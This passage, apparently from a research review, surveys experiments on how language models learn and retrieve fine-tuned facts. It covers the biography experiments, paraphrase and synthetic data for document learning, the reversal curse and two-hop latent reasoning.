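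The training data also contributed to the success with Pangolin, because it included questions that begin with the behaviour, such as which chatbot to ask for replies in German. These questions trained the model to go from "German" to "Pangolin". The data did not include Pangolin's name together with actual German text.

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with a growing share of words that begin with vowels. A model first fine-tuned on the descriptions reached an average share of 50% after four rounds, while an unmodified model took all seven. GPT-4o mini showed no such difference. Training on the descriptions of Axolotl may have made its behaviour easier to learn, but it also shortened the model's replies, and the unmodified model had no equivalent training. A fairer control would have been a model fine-tuned on descriptions of other chatbots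 in the same format.

The model's answers about its name only partly support the idea that it had recognised the chatbot. It called itself Axolotl more often in the first two rounds, then less and less often, apart from a brief rise in the fifth. By the sixth round it used the name less than before training, although it was behaving far more like Axolotl. The researchers suggest it may have been forgetting the descriptions as it trained on new text.

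## Memorised biographies that questions cannot reach

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, to rule out any influence from earlier pretraining. A model could memorise the biographies almost perfectly, be trained to answer questions about half the people, and still fail most questions about the other half.

### One biography per person

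The dataset describes 100,000 people. Each has a unique name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and the city where that employer is based. The researchers drew every attribute at random except the last, which follows from the employer. A program then wrote six sentences about each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates and keeping the attributes in the same order. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and then uses only pronouns for her as it describes her home town, her studies at MIT and her job at Meta.

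The model was a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI design. It trained on every biography 540 times. The researchers then fine-tuned it on six questions about each of 50,000 people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and asked the same questions about the other 50,000. As with definition-only aliases, the training data contained statements about the people in the test but no questions about them. But here the practice questions came after the statements instead of before.

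When completing biographies, the model predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. It also learned nearly all the answers about the people in its practice questions. On questions about everyone else, its exact-match score averaged 9.7%. Allen-Zhu and Li report this average in a second part of *Physics of Language Models*, released at the same time.

Even 9.7% makes the model look better than it was. It got 33% of birth dates right, probably because the date always came directly after the name. For the employer's city, a model that always answers "New York" scores 13.7%. If this model did no better than that, its average on the other four attributes was only

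(6 × 9.7 − 33 − 13.7) / 4 ≈ 2.9%.

Scores stayed near zero even when a model with 682 million weights was trained on each biography 1,350 times. Forgetting during fine-tuning does not explain the failure either, because scores improved only slightly with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged.

### Rewording and shuffling

Allen-Zhu and Li then changed the biographies while keeping the same model and training settings.

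| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on people without practice questions |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Paraphrases also helped models act on chatbot descriptions, but those paraphrases changed the wording and the order together. The biography experiments varied them separately, and varying the order helped more than varying the wording. Shuffling each biography only once worsened the score, presumably because the birth date no longer reliably followed the name and the model still saw each person's attributes in only one order.

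### Linking an attribute to a name

When the model predicts Anya's employer in her biography, it can use everything that comes before, including her birth date, birth city and university. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, which makes about 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people, so fewer than 1% share both with somebody else. The model could identify almost anyone from these two attributes and predict the employer without using the name. A question gives only the name, so a model that had learned to rely on the other attributes would fail.

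To see what the model had learned, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes on its activations at six points in each biography. With one biography per person, a probe identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to 100%. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was nearly 100% at the first point, when the model had processed little more than the person's name and none of the attributes.

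The researchers also trained probes on the name alone. These probes succeeded on roughly the same versions of the data as those where the fine-tuned models could answer questions. Both kinds of probe included a small trainable change to the model's token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), so they were not purely linear. The rest of the network stayed fixed.

This is good evidence that varied text leads a model to attach attributes to names, but less direct evidence that this attachment makes the questions answerable, since rewording could also have changed the model in other ways. A further experiment supports the account. When the birth date always came before the birth city but the rest of the order varied, probes identified the city much more accurately once the date had appeared, so the model was still using the date as a cue for the city.

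A model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides had similar trouble, doing well on birth dates and majors but poorly on most other attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that such a model learns to predict a word from the words most closely related to it, for example "WA" from "Bellevue", and so is less likely to connect either word to the person.

### Questions from the start

The result was very different when the model trained on the same biographies and questions together from the beginning. With only one biography per person, this mixed training produced 86.6% accuracy on people the model had seen no questions about. Accuracy was 77.7% on more natural biographies, written by Meta's Llama model.

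The order in which the model learned helps to explain this. It first learned the answers about people in the training questions, which give a name and require an attribute. It then became better at completing those people's biographies. Later, it learned the other people's biographies and became able to answer questions about them. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to students preparing for an exam with past papers. The questions probably taught the model to attach attributes to names, and it then stored the remaining biographies the same way.

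The training mixture contained four question entries for every biography, and a higher share of questions gave better results. Ordinary pretraining data has a much smaller share of questions. For example, only about 2% of the original Llama's training tokens came from the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

Varied biographies of *other* people can also help. The researchers added a second group of 100,000 people, called celebrities, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about celebrities only. Accuracy on questions about the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although its biographies had not changed. With biographies written by Llama, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding text from Wikipedia and books instead of the celebrity biographies improved the model's English but did not solve the problem, so the extra text apparently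 has to resemble the original biographies.

The web describes many real people in many different ways, so a pretrained model may already have this advantage when it meets a new fact. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found that pretrained models can use facts learned by repetition. They had eight models memorise subject-object pairs joined by a meaningless token, then fine-tuned them on a few meaningful prompts. The models learned to apply those prompts to the memorised facts. The near-zero scores on biographies therefore show what can happen when the training text is uniform, but they are a poor estimate of how a current pretrained model would do.

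### How many questions are enough

Allen-Zhu and Li always trained models on questions about half the people, but a model might need fewer questions if it had seen each fact in several wordings. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, worked out how the number of questions needed depends on the number of wordings for a very small network, with one attention layer that selects relevant earlier tokens, followed by a layer that stores facts.

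The network first trains on sentences that contain a subject, a relation phrase and an answer. Different phrases, such as "was born in" and "hails from", can express the same relation. The network then trains on questions, which contain the subject and a question marker but no relation phrase. At first it cannot answer them, because it has learned to use the phrase as a cue for the answer. Training on questions makes the marker activate the same features as the phrases. Once the marker does this for enough phrases, the network can also answer questions about facts that did not appear in this second round of training.

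Suppose there are *R* possible phrases, each fact appears with *K* of them, and the question training covers *Q* facts. If *Q* is large enough compared with *R*, the error rate on the other facts is at most

*R* × exp( −*Q* *K*² / (2*R*²) ).

With 50 phrases, five of them used for each fact, and questions about 1,000 facts, this limit is 50 × e⁻⁵, or about 34%. With questions about 2,000 facts, it falls to about 0.2%. If each fact appears with only one phrase, reaching 0.2% takes questions about 50,000 facts. Xu and Chen also prove that when *Q* × *K* is too small compared with *R*, the error stays above a fixed level even though the network has stored the facts.

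According to the formula, a modest number of questions can make many facts accessible because the questions need to cover only the ways the text expresses facts, not every fact. But the formula does not explain the failure on biographies, where each attribute had about 50 templates, each person had one biography, and the practice questions covered 50,000 people. With those numbers, the formula gives an upper limit on the error of about 0.2%, but the real model got most answers wrong.

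A likely reason is that each sentence in the theory contains only one fact, directly after its subject, so the network is never trained to predict an employer from a birth date. The proof also assumes that the vectors for all tokens are at right angles, which is impossible in a model with more tokens than dimensions.

Xu and Chen's experiments support the general trends. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on films and their directors, and its accuracy on facts that the training questions didn't cover rose with the number of phrasings and the number of questions. They also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Llama-3.2-1B, on questions about capitals. It scored 26.4% when the fine-tuning questions covered places with popular Wikipedia pages and 20.9% when they covered obscure places. The difference fits the theory, because popular places probably appear in more phrasings, but they also differ from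 obscure places in other ways.

### Active and inert facts

The biography probes examined invented facts in models trained from scratch. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) studied real facts in pretrained models. They call a fact active if it helps the model generalise when learning something new, and inert in a given task if the model can recall the fact but it doesn't help the model generalise.

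Their method starts with a relation that the model has already learned, such as which continent a place is in. They assign each continent a random animal, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tune the model on sentences about the emblems of places in an imaginary novel, where the emblem of Paris is a crab. The sentences mention neither continents nor the rule. Finally, they ask the model about places they left out of the sentences. A model that has learned the emblem of Paris should answer "crab" for Munich only if it uses the fact that both cities are in Europe.

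The experiment covered 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. The models trained on each new fact in four wordings for 20 epochs, and the test used a fifth wording. Every model learned its training facts perfectly, so any errors on the test were failures to generalise.

Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how easily a linear probe could read each original relation. For example, they took the model's activations at "Paris" in the prompt "Paris is located in" and reduced them to 16 numbers. They trained the probe, a simple classifier, to identify the continent from those numbers and tested it on places not in its training data. They also measured recall, which is how often the model itself ranked the right continent above the others.

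| Measured before fine-tuning | Correlation with generalisation afterwards, across models |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability, with all four controls | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

Linear readability still accounts for between 49% and 67% of the remaining variation in generalisation (the squares of 0.70 and 0.82) after controlling for recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training examples, and how often the subjects appear in a large collection of pretraining text. The choice of labels hardly mattered. When Mehri and Schütze replaced the animals with words from 13 other categories in one model, the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93.

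The mistakes support the same conclusion. If a fine-tuned model answered "zebra" for Munich, the researchers translated this back to "Asia" and checked whether Asia was among the probe's top three answers for Munich. After they divided the credit among several possible explanations, the probe's answers accounted for 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the wrong answers. The pretrained model's top three answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. The probe explains more errors than the pretrained model does, but most remain unexplained by either.

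The main correlation may be less surprising than it looks, because the probe and the fine-tuned model have almost the same task. Both must sort unfamiliar places into groups after training on the same examples, and replacing "Europe" with "crab" changes a group's label but not the places in it. The more informative result is that recall predicts generalisation less well. A model may reliably state which continent a city is in and still not use this when it learns about emblems.

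The study is also correlational. A stronger test would be to make a relation easier to read from a model's activations, change nothing else, and measure whether generalisation improved. The researchers didn't introduce any new names either, so we can't tell from their results whether linear readability would help a model that had just learned that "bgn" means Darwin.

### Recognising a fact before producing it

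Whether a model can answer a question about a fact it was trained on also depends on the kind of question. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight pretrained models on 150 invented facts, each in ten paraphrases. One fact was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training data contained no questions. The models learned to confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure, and to reject a wrong answer, before they could name the cure.

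The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so it did not show when the gap opened or closed. Further training on unrelated facts widened the gap again, because the models' ability to name answers declined faster than their ability to recognise them. The experiment shows that a model can fail an open question about a fact and still pass a yes-or-no question about it. It is not a strict test of out-of-context reasoning, because Davidson and colleagues told the models to reason before answering.

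### Teaching models new documents

Developers face a practical version of the biography problem when they want a model to answer questions about a manual or an archive that states each fact only once. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes continuing pretraining directly on such a small collection as ineffective and proposes using a language model to expand the collection first.

Three other papers compare the options, and in each the model must answer without seeing the documents. *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) used descriptions of 24 fictitious companies and a 7-billion-weight Mistral model. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 Wikipedia passages from SQuAD and the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5. *Inject, Align, Recover* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used documents from Common Corpus, a public collection, and several models. The table gives its results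 for the 4-billion-weight Qwen3.

| Training | Fictitious companies | SQuAD passages | Common Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 31.3% | 34.3% |
| Plain text | 13.6% | – | – |
| Paraphrases | 22.4% | 86.9% | – |
| Questions and answers | – | 89.6% | 42.4% |
| Plain text, then questions | – | – | 49.6% |
| Restructured text, then questions | – | – | 50.5% |
| Seven kinds of rewriting | – | 91.3% | – |

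The documents, models and grading differ between columns, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The companies are the cleanest test of new knowledge. Before training on the Wikipedia passages, the model already answered almost a third of the questions about them, presumably from pretraining.

The 91.3% is nearly as high as the 91.4% the original model scored with the passages in its prompt. But reaching it took 120 million tokens of machine-written text, about 4,000 times the length of the passages. Tang and colleagues produced this text with seven prompts, which asked for things such as case studies, a teacher's explanation, the implications of a passage, and questions that require critical thinking. On QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about much longer documents, training on generated questions raised a Llama model's score from 39.3% to 52.3%, and training on text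 from the seven prompts raised it to 57.0%.

Variety in the added text clearly matters, up to a point, but its content evidently matters too. A competing method, SEAL, uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the synthetic text. It reached only 74.2% on the SQuAD passages, and Tang and colleagues found its text much more repetitive than the rest. But when they reduced the budget to 22 million tokens, two of their prompts (for implications and critical-thinking questions) scored 88.2%, slightly more than the 87.7% from all seven.

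Pulivarthi and colleagues found a way to vary the text that takes less work than paraphrasing. During training, they replaced random tokens in the model's input but still required it to predict the original next token. Training this way on the original company descriptions alone gave 26.8%, more than ordinary training on nine times as much paraphrased text. Their best results came from combining the method with paraphrases. The biography experiments suggest why this could work. If the birth date is sometimes missing from the input, the model can't always use it to predict the university, so it may learn to rely more on the name. The researchers did not probe their models to check this.

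Training a model on questions about part of a collection can help it answer questions about the rest, as it did with the biographies. In one experiment, *DKL* (2026) trained models on the text of a technical book together with questions about its first three chapters. The models' answers about chapters four and five improved too.

In Kou and colleagues' results, the effects of text and questions are hard to separate. Training on questions alone gave 42.4%, or 46.8% with about as much training as the two-stage method received. The best model trained on restructured documents and then questions scored about 47.7%, and reached 50.5% only after its weights were merged with the original model's. The model trained on plain text and then questions scored 49.6%, but this isn't directly comparable either, because it started from a different Qwen3 model without instruction training. On a second collection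 of documents, training on plain text and then questions lowered Qwen3's score from 70.6% to 69.0%, while training on questions alone raised it to 75.1%.

The training also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The 4-billion-weight Qwen3 fell from 65.8% to 8.8% after training on questions alone, and to 19.5% with the full method. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the models must often have failed to answer in the required format, and the drop probably overstates how much they forgot. Larger models kept more of their abilities. After the merge, the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 scored 74.5% on MMLU, compared with 74.8% originally, while its accuracy on the documents rose from 47.2% to 62.8%.

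## Reversed questions and combined facts

Varied wording makes a learned fact easier to use, but a model can still fail on two kinds of question however many wordings it has seen. The first kind reverses the order of the training text. A model trained on "xyz refers to Cleopatra" may be able to say who xyz is but not which alias refers to Cleopatra. The second kind requires the model to combine the fact with another one without writing down the intermediate step.

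### Asking about B after training on "A is B"

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 models on statements about invented celebrities. For 30 facts the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30 the description came first. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in the same order. A third set of 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such statements are reversible. The researchers then asked about the first two sets in wordings the models had not seen. The table shows exact-match scores for GPT-3-175B.

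| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is partly an effect of the scoring, because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. This effect does not explain the reversed scores. A model that picked one of 30 names at random would score 3.3%.

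Berglund and colleagues also tested whether a description made the correct name more probable than a random one, even if the models didn't answer with it. They found no significant difference in any of 12 runs across four model sizes. In 11 of the runs, the correct name was slightly less probable.

Increasing the data to 100 facts per set, with 100 paraphrases of each, did not help the smallest GPT-3 model, which still scored 0.0% in reverse. Yet when the statement was in the prompt, all four model sizes could reverse it, scoring at least 96.7%. Fine-tuning had not stored the fact in a form that worked in both directions.

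The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked for a child of each of those parents, GPT-4 named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. The researchers acknowledge that this is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 trained on. The most likely explanation is that web pages rarely mention a parent such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer before her famous child, Tom Cruise.

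### What next-token prediction leaves out

For a document that mentions A and then B, the training loss is

L = −log p(A) − log p(B | A).

The second term rewards the model for predicting B from A. A reversed question requires the model to predict A from B, which no term in the loss measures. Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update on "A is B" changes the model's internal representation of A so that it contains information about B. Changing the representation of B as well would be sensible, they write, but the update is "myopic" and does not account for the model later needing to predict A.

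If this is right, a model with a different training objective should do better. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which learns by filling in blanks and can use the text on both sides of a gap. On one of the reversal tasks, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. A fine-tuning method designed to avoid the problem raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. The comparison with GLM supports the idea that the objective matters, but learning by filling in blanks doesn't always make facts easy to retrieve, since a model trained that way did poorly on most attributes in the biography experiments.

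Another remedy is to change the training text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every document twice, once forwards and once in reverse, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better than standard ones on reversal tasks. Collecting more text is less promising. Golovneva and colleagues note that the problem persists after trillions of tokens, because most entities are rare and a rare fact may appear in only one order.

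### Six ways to order a definition

In the alias experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran each of the six possible orders of tag, alias and entity 20 times. The table shows which orders produced the tag effect (the reliable tag's advantage after the second stage).

| Order | Example | Tag effect on naming questions | Tag effect on attribute questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, alias, entity | [tag] xyz Cleopatra | Yes | Yes |
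| Alias, tag, entity | xyz [tag] Cleopatra | Yes | Yes |
| Alias, entity, tag | xyz Cleopatra [tag] | No | Yes, but weaker |
| Entity, alias, tag | Cleopatra xyz [tag] | No | Apparently, but probably for another reason |
| Tag, entity, alias | [tag] Cleopatra xyz | No | No |
| Entity, tag, alias | Cleopatra [tag] xyz | No | No |

The tag effect appears in naming questions only when the entity comes last. In the bottom three rows, the alias follows the entity, so the model learns to predict "xyz" from "Cleopatra". The questions start from "xyz", and the model cannot produce "Cleopatra" from it. Its naming scores were very poor in all three rows, as expected from the reversal curse. A document that introduces "Cleopatra, also called xyz" may therefore do little to help the model answer later questions about xyz.

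The third row needs a different explanation, because there the alias does come before the entity. With the tag *g*, alias *a* and name *n*, the loss for this order is

L = −log p(*a*) − log p(*n* | *a*) − log p(*g* | *a*, *n*).

The second term links the alias to the name, but the model makes that prediction before it reaches the tag. The first time it trains on a new definition, the gradient of this term is the same whichever tag follows, so the tag can't strengthen or weaken the link. In the two orders that work, the alias and the tag both come before the name, so the tag can affect how the model learns to predict the name.

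The effect on attribute questions is weaker for this order but statistically very clear (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸). Perhaps after several epochs the model comes to recall the tag when it sees the alias, since it has to learn which tag follows. Probes could recover the tag from the alias in the order alias, tag, entity, which fits this idea. But the idea would not explain why naming questions show no effect.

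The result for entity, alias, tag is odder. Whether definitions were consistent made no significant difference on attribute questions in the first stage (p = 0.14), yet a gap between the tags seemed to appear in the second. The learning curves suggest that this gap is not the usual effect. Scores for the unreliable tag fell during the second stage, and so did scores for aliases that the model never saw in training. Those aliases had no definitions, so some more general change in the model's answers must have contributed. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also suspect a different mechanism.

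### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Berglund and colleagues tested reversal from the prompt with one statement at a time. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning and prompting more fully. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt, then asked it the same questions. The model passed if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives.

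| Facts | Test | Score from guessing | After fine-tuning | With the facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 statements about invented celebrities | Name from description, four options | 25% | Near zero | Near ceiling |
| 100 comparisons between nonsense entities, ten copies each | Reversed comparison, two options | 50% | Lower than from the prompt | Noticeably better |
| 69 syllogisms with nonsense words | Conclusion, six options | 17% | Above guessing | Much better |

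A typical syllogism has the premises "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" and the conclusion "All troff are yomp". Fine-tuning may have helped a little here because some conclusions are worded like the premises.

The near-zero score on celebrities is below what guessing would give, so a missing link between description and name can't fully explain it. The fine-tuned model always favored names that had come after a description in training, whichever description it was given. The score therefore reflects both a failure to reverse the facts and a bias that made the right answer less likely.

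A fourth dataset was closer to ordinary knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes", and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. Putting the facts in the prompt again gave better results overall than fine-tuning on them, even on simple rephrasings. The advantage was larger for reversals and syllogisms, and minimal for categories about which the articles stated only one fact.

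On this dataset, fine-tuning alone did produce some correct reversals. The researchers suggest that related facts can help a model infer the answer. A model that has learned that eagles have wings has some reason to call an eagle a bird, even if it has only read that "birds include eagles". Tests on isolated facts, such as those about celebrities, may therefore exaggerate how badly models reverse facts that are connected to others.

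The researchers then improved the fine-tuning data by using the model's ability to reason from its prompt. They prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, and separately to work out what each document implied when read with all the others. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these inferences raised the celebrity score nearly to the maximum, and in many of the other tests it led to higher scores than putting the facts in the prompt.

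This repair is useful, but it doesn't teach the model to reverse what it learns. The prompt for the first kind of inference contained examples of reversals, so the enlarged training data must have included many facts in the order the test required. The reasoning still took place in a context window, before the model was trained on that data.

Putting facts in the prompt isn't always better than fine-tuning. On some tests, including syllogisms, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the facts in the prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also lowered the larger model's score when the facts were in the prompt. For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only about an eighth of the documents.

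### Relations learned through new tokens alone

Fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, so when the model fails a test, it is hard to tell whether it already lacked the ability or the training impaired it. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, kept the weights of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B fixed and trained only the embeddings of new tokens added to the vocabulary. The yes-or-no training questions asked whether a relation held between two tokens, such as a < b or b < c. The test questions asked about relations that follow from these, such as a < c.

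When the training data contained only the statements needed to derive the answers (a < b, b < c and so on along a chain of ten), Llama learned to treat almost every statement as true. It accepted 97% to 99% of the valid conclusions but rejected only 1% of reversed statements such as b < a. Without the tests on false statements, its results could have been mistaken for excellent reasoning.

The researchers then added examples of other properties of the relation, including some false statements. Llama now judged conclusions two steps apart correctly 61% of the time and those nine steps apart 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model that followed the chain link by link should be less accurate over longer distances. The result makes more sense if training placed the tokens roughly in order along a line, so that small errors in position mattered less for tokens far apart. People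 also compare numbers faster and more accurately when the numbers are far apart.

The embeddings fit this account. In a two-dimensional projection, they formed a curve similar to that of ordinary numbers, though only after the researchers averaged ten runs. The final version of *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* concludes that the core of the reasoning happens during training rather than when the model answers. It also reports that the models mostly did better than chance but were not consistent on every question.

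Llama did worse when the statements were in the prompt instead of the training data, scoring only 37% to 39% on the same conclusions. Lampinen and colleagues found the opposite in most of their tests. The two studies used different models and tasks and trained different parts of the network, so neither shows whether prompting or training works better in general.

In Shaki and colleagues' experiments, Llama learned from a = b that b = a, with 75% accuracy when it trained only on the minimal statements. They argue that the reversal curse is a linguistic problem, caused by the ambiguity of "is", which can mean equality or merely introduce a description. This is unconvincing as a full explanation, because their test gives the model both tokens and asks for a yes or no, so the model never has to produce one from the other. A training question about a and b also adjusts both embeddings at once.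 The difference between GLM and Llama on the same reversal task suggests that the cause is the training objective rather than the word "is".

### From John to Tokyo to Japanese

An attribute question about an alias already requires two facts, a new one and one from pretraining. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied how a model combines such facts. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B, an open model, on facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and tested whether it would complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese".

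They describe three groups of components that work in sequence:

1. Upstream components read the prompt and form a representation of John Doe that can serve to look up a fact.
2. Informative components turn this into a representation of Tokyo. These are the parts in which fine-tuning stored the new fact.
3. Downstream components turn Tokyo into Japanese, using knowledge from pretraining.

To find them, the researchers estimated how the answer would change if they swapped a component's weights or activations between the original and the fine-tuned model. In this example, the new fact was mainly in the early and middle layers, at the words "John Doe". The step to "Japanese" happened in the late layers, at the last word of the prompt.

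A second dataset reversed the order in which the model needed the old and new facts. The model learned that John Doe was the mayor of Tokyo, then had to name the mayor of the city that contains Sensoji temple. It needed the old fact (the temple is in Tokyo) first and the new one second, and the new fact was mainly in the late layers.

Feng and colleagues checked this by keeping some layers fixed during fine-tuning. They ranked the possible answers by probability and recorded the average rank of the correct one, where 0 is best. Without fine-tuning, the average rank was between 9 and 10, about what guessing among 20 options would give.

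| Layers that could not change | New fact needed first (John → Tokyo → Japanese) | New fact needed second (temple → Tokyo → John) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model could recite the new facts perfectly in every case except the last. So it can store a fact in either part of the network, and although a recall test would not reveal which, the location determines which conclusions the model can draw. A network processes its layers in order, so the model cannot use a fact in an early step if the fact becomes available only at the end. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to store facts in both places. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2026) used another method and found a similar division, with models retrieving fine-tuned relations while processing an entity's name, just before producing the answer, or at both points.

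These results depend on the details of training. Feng and colleagues often saw the models combine facts only at certain learning rates, and they chose the rates at which this worked most reliably.

### Why the machinery must come from pretraining

The fine-tuning data mentions John Doe and Tokyo but not the language he hears around him. Nothing in the data trains the model to connect the new fact to "Japanese", so the components that make the connection must already exist and must be able to use whatever fine-tuning stores. Feng and colleagues propose that these components form during pretraining, when a model reads a consequence of a fact it has already learned. For example, a model that has learned where a person lives may then read which language that person's neighbours speak. It can memorise the second fact separately or learn to derive it from the first. Learning to derive it creates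 components that the model can also use with later facts.

This predicts that the order of the training data should matter. To test this, the researchers assigned an animal to each city and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If the animal for Tokyo is a tiger, then "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained models on facts and consequences in different orders, then taught them "dax" facts about new people and tested them on the "wug" consequences.

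Models trained on the facts first, or on facts and consequences mixed, could draw the new conclusions. Models trained on the consequences first did much worse, although they had learned the same statements. They still improved slightly, so some other mechanism must also contribute.

In a further test, the researchers tried to transplant the route from one model to another. They trained one copy of the model on facts *F* and then on their consequences, and another on facts *F′*, which assigned the same people to different cities. They added the change from the first copy's second phase of training to the second copy:

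W_graft = W_F′ + (W_F, then consequences − W_F).

Adding the change improved the average rank of the consequences that followed from *F′* from 9.13 to 1.13. If the change had contained only memorised statements, the new model would have given the old consequences instead. A control, which added the change from training on the consequences alone, reached only 8.38. The old consequences also partly transferred, with a rank of 3.30, so the first copy had both memorised statements and learned a route from facts to their consequences.

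These experiments imitate pretraining with a small set of invented relations. They show that training on facts and then on their consequences can build such a route, which is good but indirect evidence that the original pretraining built one too. They also suggest what the first stage of the alias experiment might do, since questions about an alias are consequences of its definition. But they don't explain why one tag leads to more learning than another.

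### Two new facts

In both of Feng and colleagues' datasets, one of the two facts came from pretraining. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested what happens when both facts are new. Their models learned from separate documents that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in.

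The training data included 693 such chains, with 30 paraphrases of each question. For 450 of the chains, it also included the combined question and its answer, and the test used the other 243. Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, all four scored no better than chance. In the two open models, Llama and Qwen, the correct answer was hardly more probable than a random one.

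Feng and colleagues' findings suggest that the model might fail because the facts are in the wrong layers. Balesni and colleagues therefore trained the first fact of each chain into layers 0 to 12 of Llama and the second into layers 12 to 24, but the model still failed. They had reason to expect this. If layer order were the only problem, facts scattered at random would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy would already have been near 50%. Adding a training signal that pushed the model to represent Hay internally when it read "Russ's spouse" didn't help either. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

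The model succeeded to some extent when both facts appeared in the same training document. It may not have been reasoning from two facts, because a document that mentions Russ and later Showing trains the model to predict Showing directly from Russ. The two-document chatbot tests were more like the hard case, where the facts appear in separate documents, and models had little success there too.

Balesni and colleagues then replaced one of the new facts with an old one. For instance, Llama learned that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and had to name that language's creator. Over 17 datasets of this kind, it recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, and it answered about 20% of the combined questions immediately. Since it could hardly combine facts it didn't know, it answered roughly 30% of the questions for which it knew both facts.

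The researchers speculate that the difficulty comes from the entity that links the two facts. When the model learns whom Russ married, "Hay" is an output, but when it learns where Hay was born, "Hay" is an input. The internal representation that produces "Hay" may not be usable for looking up another fact. Pretraining may already have connected the two roles for a familiar name such as Scala. That would fit the better results with one old fact, but the researchers do not explain the difference. On this account, aliases for famous people are a favourable case, and a model would probably be much worse at using an alias defined by a second alias. Mehri and Schütze measured linear readability and found that even among old facts, some support new conclusions better than others.

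### Two and three steps in recent models

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested larger models on facts that they already knew. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model must recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, without writing down the number. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, better than the later Opus 4.5.

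| Experiment | First fact | Second fact | Result without written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, John's language | New | Pretraining | Correct answer ranked first |
| Feng and colleagues, the mayor | Pretraining | New | Average rank 1.80 |
| Balesni and colleagues, separate documents | New | New | Chance |
| Balesni and colleagues, same document | New | New | Above chance |
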